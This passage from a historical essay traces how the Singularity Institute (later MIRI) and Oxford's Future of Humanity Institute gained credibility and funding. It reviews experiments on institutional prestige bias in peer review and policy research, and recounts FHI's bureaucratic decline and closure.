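Yudkowsky replied that a tool has hidden dangers, so its designers would need the same expertise as the designers of a safe agent. People may do harm, for instance, by following a plan too complicated for them to understand. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful, so even if six teams are careful enough to build only tools, a seventh may not be. This answer seems stronger because it doesn't depend on any particular design. It is also a partial concession, since it makes the danger depend partly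 on what people choose to build.

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario was unlikely because it needed many specific things to be true at once. Muehlhauser answered that there was a case for having experts on AI risk even without a sudden jump in intelligence, because machines would eventually do most tasks and might not do them in ways people liked. This argument is more modest than the one in Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter, and easier to accept.

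The rest of Karnofsky's critique concerned the organisation. He listed the theft, the small number of publications per person, and a belief among staff and supporters, for which he saw little evidence, that they were unusually rational. He was also unimpressed by the famous names associated with the institute because, as far as he could tell, neither Thiel nor Kurzweil agreed with its specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from openness and strong institutions.

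Muehlhauser conceded much of this. The institute had won court judgments against the two thieves, and several people now checked its accounts. He said it lacked impressive endorsements mainly because it had not tried very hard to get them. Its board of advisers included Bostrom, but when Muehlhauser took over and telephoned the advisers, most were pleasantly surprised, because nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

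He did note, as one sign of outside recognition, that the leading AI textbook discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro but ignored machine ethics, an older and much larger academic field. This is good evidence that AI specialists could notice people without university posts, although the Yudkowsky work it cited was the chapter published by Oxford University Press.

Being part of Oxford would have helped the Singularity Institute with many of the complaints about the organisation, because a university provides accountants, appointment panels and colleagues who expect publications. It could not have resolved the objections to the argument, which Bostrom's group would have had to answer just as Yudkowsky's did.

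### Whether papers were worth writing

Not all of the institute's supporters wanted it to publish more papers. In June 2012 a contributor to LessWrong called papers a terrible way to discuss friendly AI, because journals are slow, have few readers and favour familiar opinions. A graduate student had told the contributor about a paper that took hundreds of hours over a year to get into print. In any case, the contributor argued, academic prestige comes mainly from positions at elite universities, which most of the institute's staff did not have.

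Muehlhauser agreed that most of the thinking happened elsewhere. The day before, he had spent three hours discussing friendly AI with Yudkowsky, Salamon and Paul Christiano, and they had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could. When he listed his reasons for writing papers, it did not even occur to him to include original research. He gave these instead:

- Busy people use peer review to decide what to read.
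- A clear paper saves the staff from explaining the same ideas to every newcomer.
- Papers show outsiders that a group is capable of serious research.
- Writing a paper forces the author to be clear and to connect each claim to the existing evidence.

He also wanted prestige, but only with particular readers whose help the institute needed. He believed many of them would not check whether an author worked at an elite university, but would notice whether the author wrote clearly and cited related work. For example, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", a recent paper from the institute, had no authors with elite affiliations, but he thought it looked "much less crankish" than *Creating Friendly AI*. He complained that every other paragraph of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky could mean five different things. He also noted that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* cited nobody, even though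 philosophers had discussed some of its questions for centuries.

If Muehlhauser was right, the institute could gain much of the credibility it needed without a university, but his evidence was thin. He named two people who he thought had become interested through Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste": Jason Matheny, who went on to write the 2007 article on extinction in *Risk Analysis*, and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. That paper had an Oxford author and a respected journal as well as a clear argument, so these examples can't show which of the three mattered. Another participant in the discussion recalled that Bostrom's papers had drawn him in partly because they were peer-reviewed, but mostly because they were clear, rigorous and self-contained. His recollection supports Muehlhauser, though it may understate the effect of prestige, since few people like to think a famous name impressed them.

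The critic replied that anyone can write a clear blog post with references, which was a good point. Muehlhauser said this was harder than it sounded, and that Yudkowsky in particular struggled with it. Once an author had done that much work, sending the result to a journal took little extra effort. The institute's researchers could also withdraw a paper if a journal demanded thirty hours of pointless changes, because their careers did not depend on publishing it. This freedom saves time but makes peer review a weaker test, since authors can keep trying until they find referees who ask for less.

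Having an Oxford co-author did not guarantee publication either. Muehlhauser and Bostrom had written a paper for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large association of computer scientists, and Muehlhauser feared that the editors would find it too philosophical. In 2014, *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers, published an article by the two men on friendly AI.

### What the two groups gave each other

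FHI lent its name to two websites that published the institute's writers. In 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of reasoning that FHI sponsored, and many of Yudkowsky's Sequences first appeared there. In 2009 his essays moved to LessWrong, which both groups described as a joint project. One of Sotala's readers described FHI's contribution to LessWrong as "primarily endorsement, a link", and Hanson's writing on Overcoming Bias. Hanson was an unpaid associate of FHI, so the arrangement cost Oxford very little.

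The Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) name was still useful to the Singularity Institute. When a critic complained that the Singularity Institute had no public tie to any mainstream institution, a supporter answered that LessWrong was a joint project with a research institute at Oxford. That was true, but nothing suggests that anyone at Oxford checked Yudkowsky's essays before he posted them. In 2013, the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, published the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky as a book and introduced Hanson by both his FHI title and his economics professorship.

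FHI got people and ideas in return. The Singularity Summit had drawn Chalmers to the subject. Shulman wrote papers with Bostrom while working for the Singularity Institute, and Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's first technical researchers on AI safety, had been a research associate there before FHI hired him.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom described this division of labour in similar terms. Bostrom said that a university made it easier to interest academics, recruit postdoctoral researchers, and reach policymakers and the media. He said an independent group had less bureaucracy and could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds. Yudkowsky is the obvious example, since an FHI appointment panel would have been very unlikely to give him a research fellowship in 2006, whatever Bostrom thought of his work.

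The arrangement became more explicit in October 2013, when Karnofsky met Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and two younger researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is a transcript of the meeting. Muehlhauser said that MIRI now concentrated on mathematical research, partly because it got much more "traction with academia" than work on strategy. FHI and other groups had taken over the strategy work.

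The institute had rarely had critics like Steinhardt and Amodei in its early years. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem, or that builders had to include safety from the start. Amodei asked about image-recognition systems, whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and doubted that an AI containing them would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky said he would accept most such systems as components but worried about anything that could control how an AI rewrote itself. Nobody won the argument, which no university had arranged, but it was at least as demanding as most refereeing.

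### The same argument in a different book

Karnofsky changed his mind soon afterwards. He explained why in 2016 in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell and which he helped to run. His reasons are directly relevant to how much Oxford mattered.

In 2012 he assumed that experts ignored the Singularity Institute because they knew of strong arguments against it. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that most of their colleagues had no particular counterargument. They were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it.

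Then *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. MIRI had been making similar points for years, so evidently few of those colleagues had read them, or at least remembered them.

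This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the question, and it suggests that who made the argument mattered a great deal. But Bostrom's book differed from MIRI's work in more than the Oxford name, and we can't tell from one book how much each difference mattered. Karnofsky also thought that Bostrom had stated the case more clearly and carefully than MIRI, as Muehlhauser's theory would predict. A university press had published Bostrom's version as a single book, whereas MIRI's was spread over reports, chapters and hundreds of blog posts. The book was also better timed, since machine learning had made rapid progress in the preceding two years.

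Karnofsky concluded that no existing academic field had the expertise to judge AI risk, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. This put an Oxford professor and a nonprofit's researchers on the same level. He also gave up the test he had applied in 2011, and now thought that a lack of endorsements from recognised experts was much weaker evidence against an argument than he had supposed.

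### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy began to fund both groups in 2016. That year it gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations" about its research. It had found the work hard to evaluate, so it arranged reviews of five results that MIRI considered among its best, in effect organising its own peer review. It remained unconvinced that MIRI's approach was better than other kinds of safety research. It also worried that a larger grant would look like too strong an endorsement, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* (2017). By then Open Philanthropy's money was a sign of credibility, much like the affiliations the institute had sought in 2011.

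The later grants were much bigger. MIRI received $3.75 million in 2017, $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, which brought the total to about $14.6 million. A committee set the amount of the last grant. Its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. MIRI could get this money without a university, but it needed standing within that movement.

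FHI received more overall. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to it, worth about $20.4 million, but much of this was for other purposes, including biosecurity, doctoral students and a training programme for young researchers. Only one grant, of about $2 million, is listed under AI risk. The largest, of $12.3 million, covered AI and several other subjects. Even if FHI spent both of these grants entirely on AI, the total of $14.2 million would be slightly less than MIRI received. Some of the other six presumably supported AI work too, so it isn't clear which group received more for it.

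Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives the reasons for the $2 million grant. Beckstead, who investigated it, praised Bostrom's originality, called *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output, and valued the institute's collaboration with DeepMind. He did not list the Oxford name among FHI's strengths, but he worried that FHI's limited technical skill in machine learning might reduce its credibility. Beckstead had been a research fellow at FHI and knew its work well, so he needed to rely on the Oxford name less than most people would.

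Being at Oxford did help FHI raise other income. FHI had about £1 million a year in 2017, mostly from academic grants. Its funders included the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust, which mainly support researchers at universities and similar institutions. MIRI depended much more on a single donor, Open Philanthropy, which it expected to provide roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2020).

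## Experiments on whether an institution's name changes how a claim is judged

AI researchers took *Superintelligence* more seriously than anything MIRI had written, but the book was also clearer than MIRI's work and better timed. Researchers can separate the effect of a name from that of the text by showing different readers the same text under different names. Nobody seems to have tried this with an argument about AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on policy reports and on academic papers in other fields.

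### What Merton and Gieryn would predict

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in "The Matthew Effect in Science" (1968) that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. He named the effect after a verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who already have plenty receive more. In one of his examples, a committee of the British Association rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh as the work of a crank because it arrived without his name on it. The committee found merit in the paper after learning who had written it. Merton thought the effect was unfair to individuals but somewhat useful to readers, who cannot read everything and need a way to choose.

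Thomas Gieryn, another sociologist, introduced the term "boundary-work" in 1983 for the ways scientists distinguish science from non-science. He noticed that the Victorian physicist John Tyndall emphasized science's practical uses and experimental basis when arguing against the clergy, but its theoretical side and pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when arguing against engineers. Gieryn concluded that scientists move the boundary according to what they stand to gain or lose, such as money, authority or freedom from interference.

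If Merton was right, readers should have given Bostrom more credit than Yudkowsky for the same argument, and the gap should have grown as Bostrom became better known. That fits the warmer reception of *Superintelligence*. But Gieryn's account suggests that an Oxford philosophy post helps only with people who accept that philosophers can be experts on the subject, and AI researchers who worried about their field's reputation had a reason to deny that.

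### The same paper under different names

The most famous of these experiments is hard to interpret. Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, one from each of 12 respected journals. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that an article was a resubmission. The journals rejected eight of the nine undetected articles, often for "serious methodological flaws", and 16 of the 18 referees advised against publication.

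Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the real names, so they had no comparison. The journals normally rejected 80% of submissions, and at that rate at least eight of nine ordinary papers would be rejected about 44% of the time. But these papers had already been accepted once. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) mentions a test at a machine learning conference which suggested that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers the first had chosen. If psychology journals were about as consistent, they would accept at most one of the nine between 0.2% and 9% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the rejections, though some findings may have looked less new by then. Peters and Ceci also changed the authors' names and institutions together, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

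*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an author's fame alone changes how reviewers judge a paper. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. Both men worked at Chapman University, so the affiliation was the same whichever name appeared. A journal editor sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper, and 534 people returned reports. The table gives the recommendations of the 313 whose invitation named no author.

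| Author's name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

These differences are very large for an unchanged text. Smith's name even raised ratings of whether the data supported the conclusions, which reviewers could check in the manuscript. It also made people more likely to accept. Of those who answered an invitation to review, 39% agreed when it named Smith, compared with 31% when it named no author and 29% when it named Inoua.

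A fake submission to an orthopaedics journal had a similar result, as Tomkins and colleagues report. Reviewers who saw it attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons liked it significantly better than those who saw no names. But a Nobel laureate and two past presidents are extreme cases. In 2005 Bostrom had an Oxford address but was far less famous than Smith, so experiments on institutions are more relevant to FHI's early years.

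### Computer science conferences

Tomkins and colleagues ran an experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided 242 reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Nearly all of the 500 papers got two reviewers from each group. The researchers then asked whether the reviewers who saw the names favoured certain papers more than the blind reviewers' ratings would predict.

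The odds of a positive review were 1.58 times as high for a paper from one of the top 50 computer science universities, 1.63 times as high for one with a famous author, and 2.10 times as high for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper would otherwise have a 30% chance of a positive review, coming from a top university would raise that chance to about 40%, and coming from a top company would raise it to about 47%.

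Some of the apparent advantage of a top university's name may reflect real quality. Tomkins and colleagues judged each paper's quality from the scores of its two blind reviewers, who agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38). If papers from top universities have strengths that two reviewers often miss, the reviewers who saw the names may have noticed those strengths, and the calculation would wrongly credit the university's name. Reviewers who saw the names also bid more for papers from top universities and companies. The experiment ended before the organisers made their final decisions.

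The latest evidence from AI researchers suggests a smaller effect. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined the records of ICLR, a large machine learning conference where reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. An "area chair" decides on papers whose review scores are close to the acceptance threshold. Among 10,416 such papers from 2019 to 2025, those without an author from a top-25 institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted than others with the same scores. In 2026 the gap was 2.8 points. The 2026 figure is more convincing because randomly shuffling the prestige labels seldom produced a gap that large, whereas shuffling the earlier data often produced gaps as large as the ones observed.

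Nearly all of the gap in the earlier years came from papers that their authors had posted online before the decision, so an area chair could have known who wrote them. The gap was 3.4 points for those papers and 0.2 for the rest. This is not an experiment, because authors choose whether to post a paper, but one would expect this pattern if names influenced chairs.

Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether the chairs were being unfair. If the chairs held less prestigious institutions to a higher standard, the papers they accepted from those institutions should be better than the other accepted papers. These papers instead got slightly fewer citations, so the chairs may have been using the institution as a fairly accurate clue to quality. But if Merton was right, famous institutions attract citations partly because they are famous, so citations can't show whether the chairs were fair.

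Replacing human referees with AI would not remove institutional bias. *Prestige over merit* (2025) audited language models acting as reviewers and found that they strongly favoured prestigious institutions even when the papers were identical.

### Experiments that found little or nothing

The main evidence on the other side comes from Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*. They asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract, and varied only whether its author worked at a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one, or a less prestigious one abroad. Any overall difference in ratings was probably smaller than 0.3 points on a 16-point scale. Two of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, and in one of these, political scientists were less willing to put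 the abstract on a conference programme when it came from the prestigious university.

This experiment is larger than the others and isolates the institution's name better than Peters and Ceci did. But the scientists' answers had no consequences, and they had to read the abstract whoever wrote it. Nielsen and colleagues point out that prestige may matter more when people decide what to read. FHI's name could have brought the argument for AI risk many readers in this way without making any of them less critical.

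Names can also harm an author. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 field experiments on peer review, about 18 of which concerned hiding authors' names. He concluded that names change reviewers' behaviour, but not always in the same direction. At the *American Economic Review*, hiding names lowered the acceptance rate from 14.1% to 10.6%, but made little difference for authors from the top five departments. At the *British Medical Journal*, reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend rejection.

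The medical experiment also measured how well reviewers catch errors. The editors put eight errors into a paper before sending it out, and the reviewers found about two of them on average. Knowing the authors' names changed the reviewers' verdicts but not how many errors they found.

In a trial by Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, reviewers rated 530 conference submissions both with and without authors' names. Reviewers who saw the names favoured submissions with senior coauthors, but their ratings were not noticeably more accurate. For the submissions that became talks, neither kind of rating predicted how good the talk was, and both predicted eventual publication about equally well.

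### Civil servants and policy research

Officials often have to decide whose report to trust. Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, asked policy analysts in the government of British Columbia to judge the credibility of research summaries on the minimum wage and income tax. Half saw the true sources. For the other half, he randomly reassigned the sources among universities, think tanks and advocacy groups.

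In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein gave two examples of the results. When a summary from the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank, appeared to come from the University of Toronto, the odds that an analyst would rate it in a higher credibility category nearly quadrupled. If 30% of analysts would otherwise have found a report credible, quadrupling the odds would raise that to about 63%. When a summary by Toronto economists appeared to come from a left-wing think tank, the odds fell by 68%. Overall, analysts trusted universities most and advocacy groups least.

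The result held up when Doberstein repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, as he reported in *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017). Across the four provinces, 701 analysts took part.

These analysts may have had good reason to be careful, since think tanks with a political purpose usually reach conclusions that suit it. Doberstein accepted that, but told UBC Okanagan News in *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016) that many officials seemed to be giving academics "a free pass".

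The comparison with AI risk is fairly close. If an official in 2008 had received the same paper from FHI and from the Singularity Institute, one copy would have carried the name of a university and the other the name of a nonprofit that raised money to solve the problem the paper described. Doberstein's results suggest the official would have trusted FHI's copy more. FHI did advise many more official bodies than the Singularity Institute did.

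### Where trust in an affiliation makes sense

An affiliation is useful evidence when people who hold it are more often right than people who don't. Suppose a reader cannot tell whether an argument is valid and thinks the chances are even. If valid arguments come from Oxford philosophers three times as often as invalid ones do, relative to the number of each, learning that an Oxford philosopher wrote it should raise the probability from 50% to 75%. The rule is

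odds after seeing the name = odds before × P(name | valid) / P(name | invalid)

where P(name | valid) means the probability that a valid argument carries that name. If the name is equally common among valid and invalid arguments, the ratio is 1 and the reader has learned nothing.

The Toronto economists in Doberstein's experiment were writing about wages, which economists study. He did not test whether analysts would also have trusted a Toronto philosopher on the minimum wage. A trial in Peru comes closer to testing this. Hawkins reports in *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge* that researchers invited more than 2,000 officials to use a website summarising over 400 studies. The officials showed far more interest when the message came from American students than when it came from Peruvian ones, although the students had not written the studies and their nationality was no evidence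 of the studies' quality.

Oxford philosophers who wrote about AI were somewhere between these cases. A post in the philosophy faculty is good evidence that someone can reason well about concepts, but much weaker evidence that their forecasts about software are right. For the same reason, philosophers are doubtful referees of such forecasts.

Suppose the case for AI risk needs both a valid argument and a correct forecast about technology, and each independently has a 50% chance of being right. If the Oxford name raises the argument's chance to 75% but is no evidence about the forecast, the chance that both are right is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%. A reader who lets the name raise both to 75% will get 56% and conclude that the case is more likely right than wrong. These numbers are invented, but the mistake is easy to make because a paper has one byline for all its claims.

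Some people at FHI knew something about computing. Ord had trained in computer science, and Bostrom's 1997 forecast of hardware speeds turned out well. But these are facts about two people, and a reader would have to look them up because the university's address doesn't reveal them.

If a referee was kinder to a paper because it came from Oxford, a reader who trusts it both because its author is at Oxford and because it passed peer review is also partly counting the affiliation twice. Hiding the names from referees prevents this when they can't guess who wrote the paper, but they often can, and in a field as small as AI risk they probably would have.

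### The charge of borrowed authority

Some critics think that AI risk owes much of its standing to elite universities and rich donors. In one of the best-known criticisms, "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group had defined existential risk for everyone else, using a mixture of transhumanism, utilitarian ethics and concern for the very distant future that they called the "techno-utopian approach". They also objected that the field depended on a few like-minded funders, and asked for more varied funding and methods and more public involvement. Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication for fear of offending those funders.

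Cremer worked at FHI and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They criticised who studied the risk that humanity might destroy itself, and how, but they did not deny the risk. Their affiliations presumably helped their criticism get attention.

In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They described a community in which recruiting people and producing knowledge supported each other, and whose members had spread into technology companies, universities and policy organisations. An outsider who sees the same claim in a forecast, a paper and an official's briefing may assume these sources are independent when they come from people who read and fund one another.

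One correct reply is that none of this shows the claims are false, which would also be true if the donors had supported the other side. The critics can accept this because they are asking why people believed the claims, and the experiments on prestige make their explanation more plausible.

Defenders can also point out that the belief came before the money. The Singularity Institute had very little money in its early years, and nobody joined it for prestige. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks donors invented the worry, but it does less to explain why the worry later reached governments. Salaries, fellowships and conferences surely helped with that.

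Cremer and Kemp's criticism of utilitarian ethics applies to "Astronomical Waste", whose argument depends on the value of trillions of future people. But someone who thinks AI may kill everyone now alive has enough reason to worry without counting future people.

The best evidence against the charge is that people with other sources of authority came to agree. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on neural networks, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised it, had received money from Open Philanthropy, but neither man owed his reputation to a donor or to Oxford's philosophers. Readers may have trusted them too much as well, since Hinton's reputation is an excellent reason to believe him about neural networks but a weaker one to believe him about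 whether humanity will survive them.

### Officials, journalists, donors and AI researchers

The findings apply best to officials, since Doberstein tested officials, but he asked them about familiar subjects, on which any of the summaries might have been right. The same increase in odds has less effect on a claim that sounds absurd. If an official gives the claim a 2% chance and a university's name quadruples the odds, the probability is still under 8%. That may persuade the official to keep reading, but it isn't enough to change a policy. The British officials at the 2008 workshop came to Oxford and listened to Bostrom, but the group's recommendations left AI out.

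None of these experiments tested journalists. The closest comparison is Huber and colleagues' experiment, where more people agreed to read a paper when the invitation carried a famous name, because journalists also have to choose whom to call, often in a hurry. Journalists also like surprises, and it is more surprising for an Oxford professor to expect machines to end the world than for a blogger to. The name might therefore matter more to a reporter than to a referee, but this is a guess.

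Donors are harder still to generalise about, because a few large ones supplied most of the money and they behaved differently from one another. Thiel and Tallinn supported the Singularity Institute without waiting for a university to approve of it. GiveWell asked for outside credentials, but Karnofsky spent years examining the argument and came to rely on credentials less. Someone who studies a question for that long has less need of an institution's name as evidence. The name probably matters more to donors who give small sums or have to justify a grant to a committee.

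Oxford's name probably had only a modest effect on AI researchers. The experiments at their conferences concern institutions that are prestigious in computer science, which a philosophy faculty is not. Gieryn would expect some researchers to see a philosophy affiliation as a sign that the writer is an outsider. At WSDM, a top company's name seemed to help a paper even more than a top university's. If that is typical, "Safely Interruptible Agents" gained more with AI researchers from Orseau's post at DeepMind, which Google owned, than from Armstrong's at Oxford.

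## What the university tie cost, and what followed the closure

Being part of Oxford also had drawbacks for FHI, and they grew as the institute did. In the early years, the main one was the demand on research time. Sandberg recalls that FHI's few members "felt strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible", meaning papers that people in an established field would recognise as their kind of work. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. Unpaid associates presumably wrote some of these, but two journal papers a month is a lot for a director and three researchers.

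Some of this work was on subjects that FHI would not have chosen. Bostrom himself complained about having to "chase academic funding pots" when he wrote online to possible donors, one of whom had noticed how few of FHI's staff worked on AI. He blamed the lack of unrestricted money, and wrote that it would be "unfortunate" if donors held the less relevant work against FHI. He was asking for money, so he had a reason to play down FHI's interest in its other subjects. But without private money FHI did have to take grants for other topics, and that work then put off private donors who cared about AI.

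Sandberg thinks the insurance study for Amlin was the first time Oxford's philosophers had collaborated with industry. It produced a scoring system for the risk that many insurers would fail together, and he calls it useful but "not a natural fit". FHI later passed the work to another Oxford institute. Sandberg loved the project, according to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), so the loss to FHI was the other work he could have done in those years.

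### Whom FHI could hire

The university's rules also limited whom FHI could employ. Sandberg recalls that FHI had to satisfy the outside members of its appointment panels, and that it found it nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for anyone whose discipline belonged to another faculty. This was awkward because the institute needed computer scientists. FHI also could not hire people without a conventional academic career, usually a research post at an elite university. He says this sometimes prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

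These rules were frustrating, but they were also part of what made the Oxford name valuable. If Bostrom could have hired anyone he liked, outsiders would have learned from a post at FHI only that he thought well of the person who held it. Panels with the power to reject candidates will sometimes reject the wrong people, but FHI could not have kept the credit for passing their review if it had picked the reviewers itself.

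Dismissing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible. FHI got around this by offering contracts of only two or three years, which let Bostrom take a chance on unusual people and part with those who were not a good fit. FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30% of these hires. In an online discussion of Sandberg's report, the philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out that established academics, especially those with families, will rarely give up a permanent job for a temporary one. FHI therefore tended to attract people early in their careers, who had less experience of how universities work.

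Bostrom's staff had no teaching duties, and they felt less pressure to publish in the traditional way as donors became more generous. By about 2015 the constraint on FHI's research had largely gone, and its difficulties were increasingly with administration.

### Forty staff and 308 emails

*Superintelligence* made FHI famous and brought in large donations. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to set up a programme on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage AI. His team became FHI's largest. In 2018 FHI started a programme that gave young researchers two years to explore its subjects, and another that paid for doctoral students. Just before the pandemic FHI had around 40 staff, ten times as many as in its first years, plus interns and visitors, and it was running out of room for desks.

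Every new post and grant had to go through the Faculty's office. Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who had started at FHI as a volunteer doing menial office work, once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had already approved it. His colleagues began to use "the Oxford" as a joke unit of work, equal to 308 emails. At three minutes an email, that is about two working days, which is far too much for a small grant but not a serious loss to an institute. The delay probably did more harm than the work itself, because an institute that hires for two years at a time cannot wait long for each decision.

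The Faculty had reasons to find the arrangement odd too. Most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers. Ough says that FHI had become larger than the body that housed it. Oxford has one of the largest groups of philosophers in the world, though, so he may be counting only the Faculty's own employees. Bostrom thought the Faculty's administrators were used to appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them forty years later. He was exaggerating, but a department's office staff would reasonably expect a few appointments a year, while FHI wanted dozens.

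In 2018 FHI received the largest donation in the Faculty's history. Sandberg says much of it stayed unspent, at first because the Faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later because the Faculty stopped hiring. Several FHI staff told Ough that relations with the Faculty had worsened in 2018, when it got a new chair. The chair declined to comment. In late 2020 FHI learned it could no longer recruit or raise money. The Faculty occasionally relaxed the hiring ban after negotiation, but never for long.

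In 2021 the AI governance group left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions. FHI lost its largest team, but the work continued, and the group could now hire whom it wanted. FHI also lost many of its junior researchers because of the freeze. They were on short contracts and FHI could not easily replace them, though Sandberg says they have done very well elsewhere.

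An institute that studies emergencies needs to be able to act during one, and the delays could prevent that, as Jan Kulveit found when he tried to expand his COVID-19 forecasts. During the first wave, Kulveit and his colleagues built a forecasting website that reached 10,000 users a day, and they advised several governments. He then wanted to forecast the second wave for the whole world, and a donor offered to pay. Part of the grant would have gone to software engineers outside the university, and Oxford found the grant too difficult to accept. Kulveit gave up the expansion and began to worry that the same thing would happen with other risks that FHI studied. Nobody can say how much the expanded forecasts would have helped.

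FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. That is not very surprising, because if a university lets one donor negotiate for a department, other donors will soon try to do the same.

### Who let the relationship fail

FHI's former members disagree about whom to blame. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy" in a statement quoted in the Oxford Times article *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. Flynn wrote more bluntly that Oxford killed FHI.

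Sandberg also listed FHI's own failures. He thought its members had put too little effort into university politics, had several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take a message, and had kept the informal habits of a small group for too long. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* reproduces other remarks in which he compared Oxford to a coral reef, where odd fish can live safely in the many holes. FHI, he said, grew too big for its hole and could not enlarge it without upsetting the neighbours.

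Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran FHI's administration from 2011, thought Bostrom's incompetence in managing the relationship with the university was probably the biggest single cause of the closure. When he arrived, FHI's staff regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to see him, and they agreed to meet once a month. He found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the proper procedures, and that ignoring them had made a great deal of extra work for the administrator. The administrator later worked on an Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

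Ó hÉigeartaigh is describing his own success, but his account is specific and fits the small grievances that Ough heard about. FHI's staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's email. They once bought a visitor a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty kept paying for it. Each problem was minor, but the Faculty's staff had to sort them all out, which would have made them less willing to help when FHI needed a favour.

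In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the programme for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom and FHI's staff, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated badly and put his own research before FHI's relations with Oxford. Somebody passed the letter to the Faculty, against Cotton-Barratt's intentions. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meaning but believed it set FHI back by about a year. Carla Zoe Cremer later told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was a good quality in a philosopher but perhaps a bad one in the head of an institute.

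Flynn and Ó hÉigeartaigh may both be right, because they describe different times. Ó hÉigeartaigh left for Cambridge well before the freeze, and accepts that by then the resentment on both sides may have been too deep to repair. Flynn came later, when a monthly meeting might no longer have been enough. The Faculty's own view is missing, and nearly everything known about its motives comes from people whose institute it closed. The rest is the impression of an academic in another department that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI.

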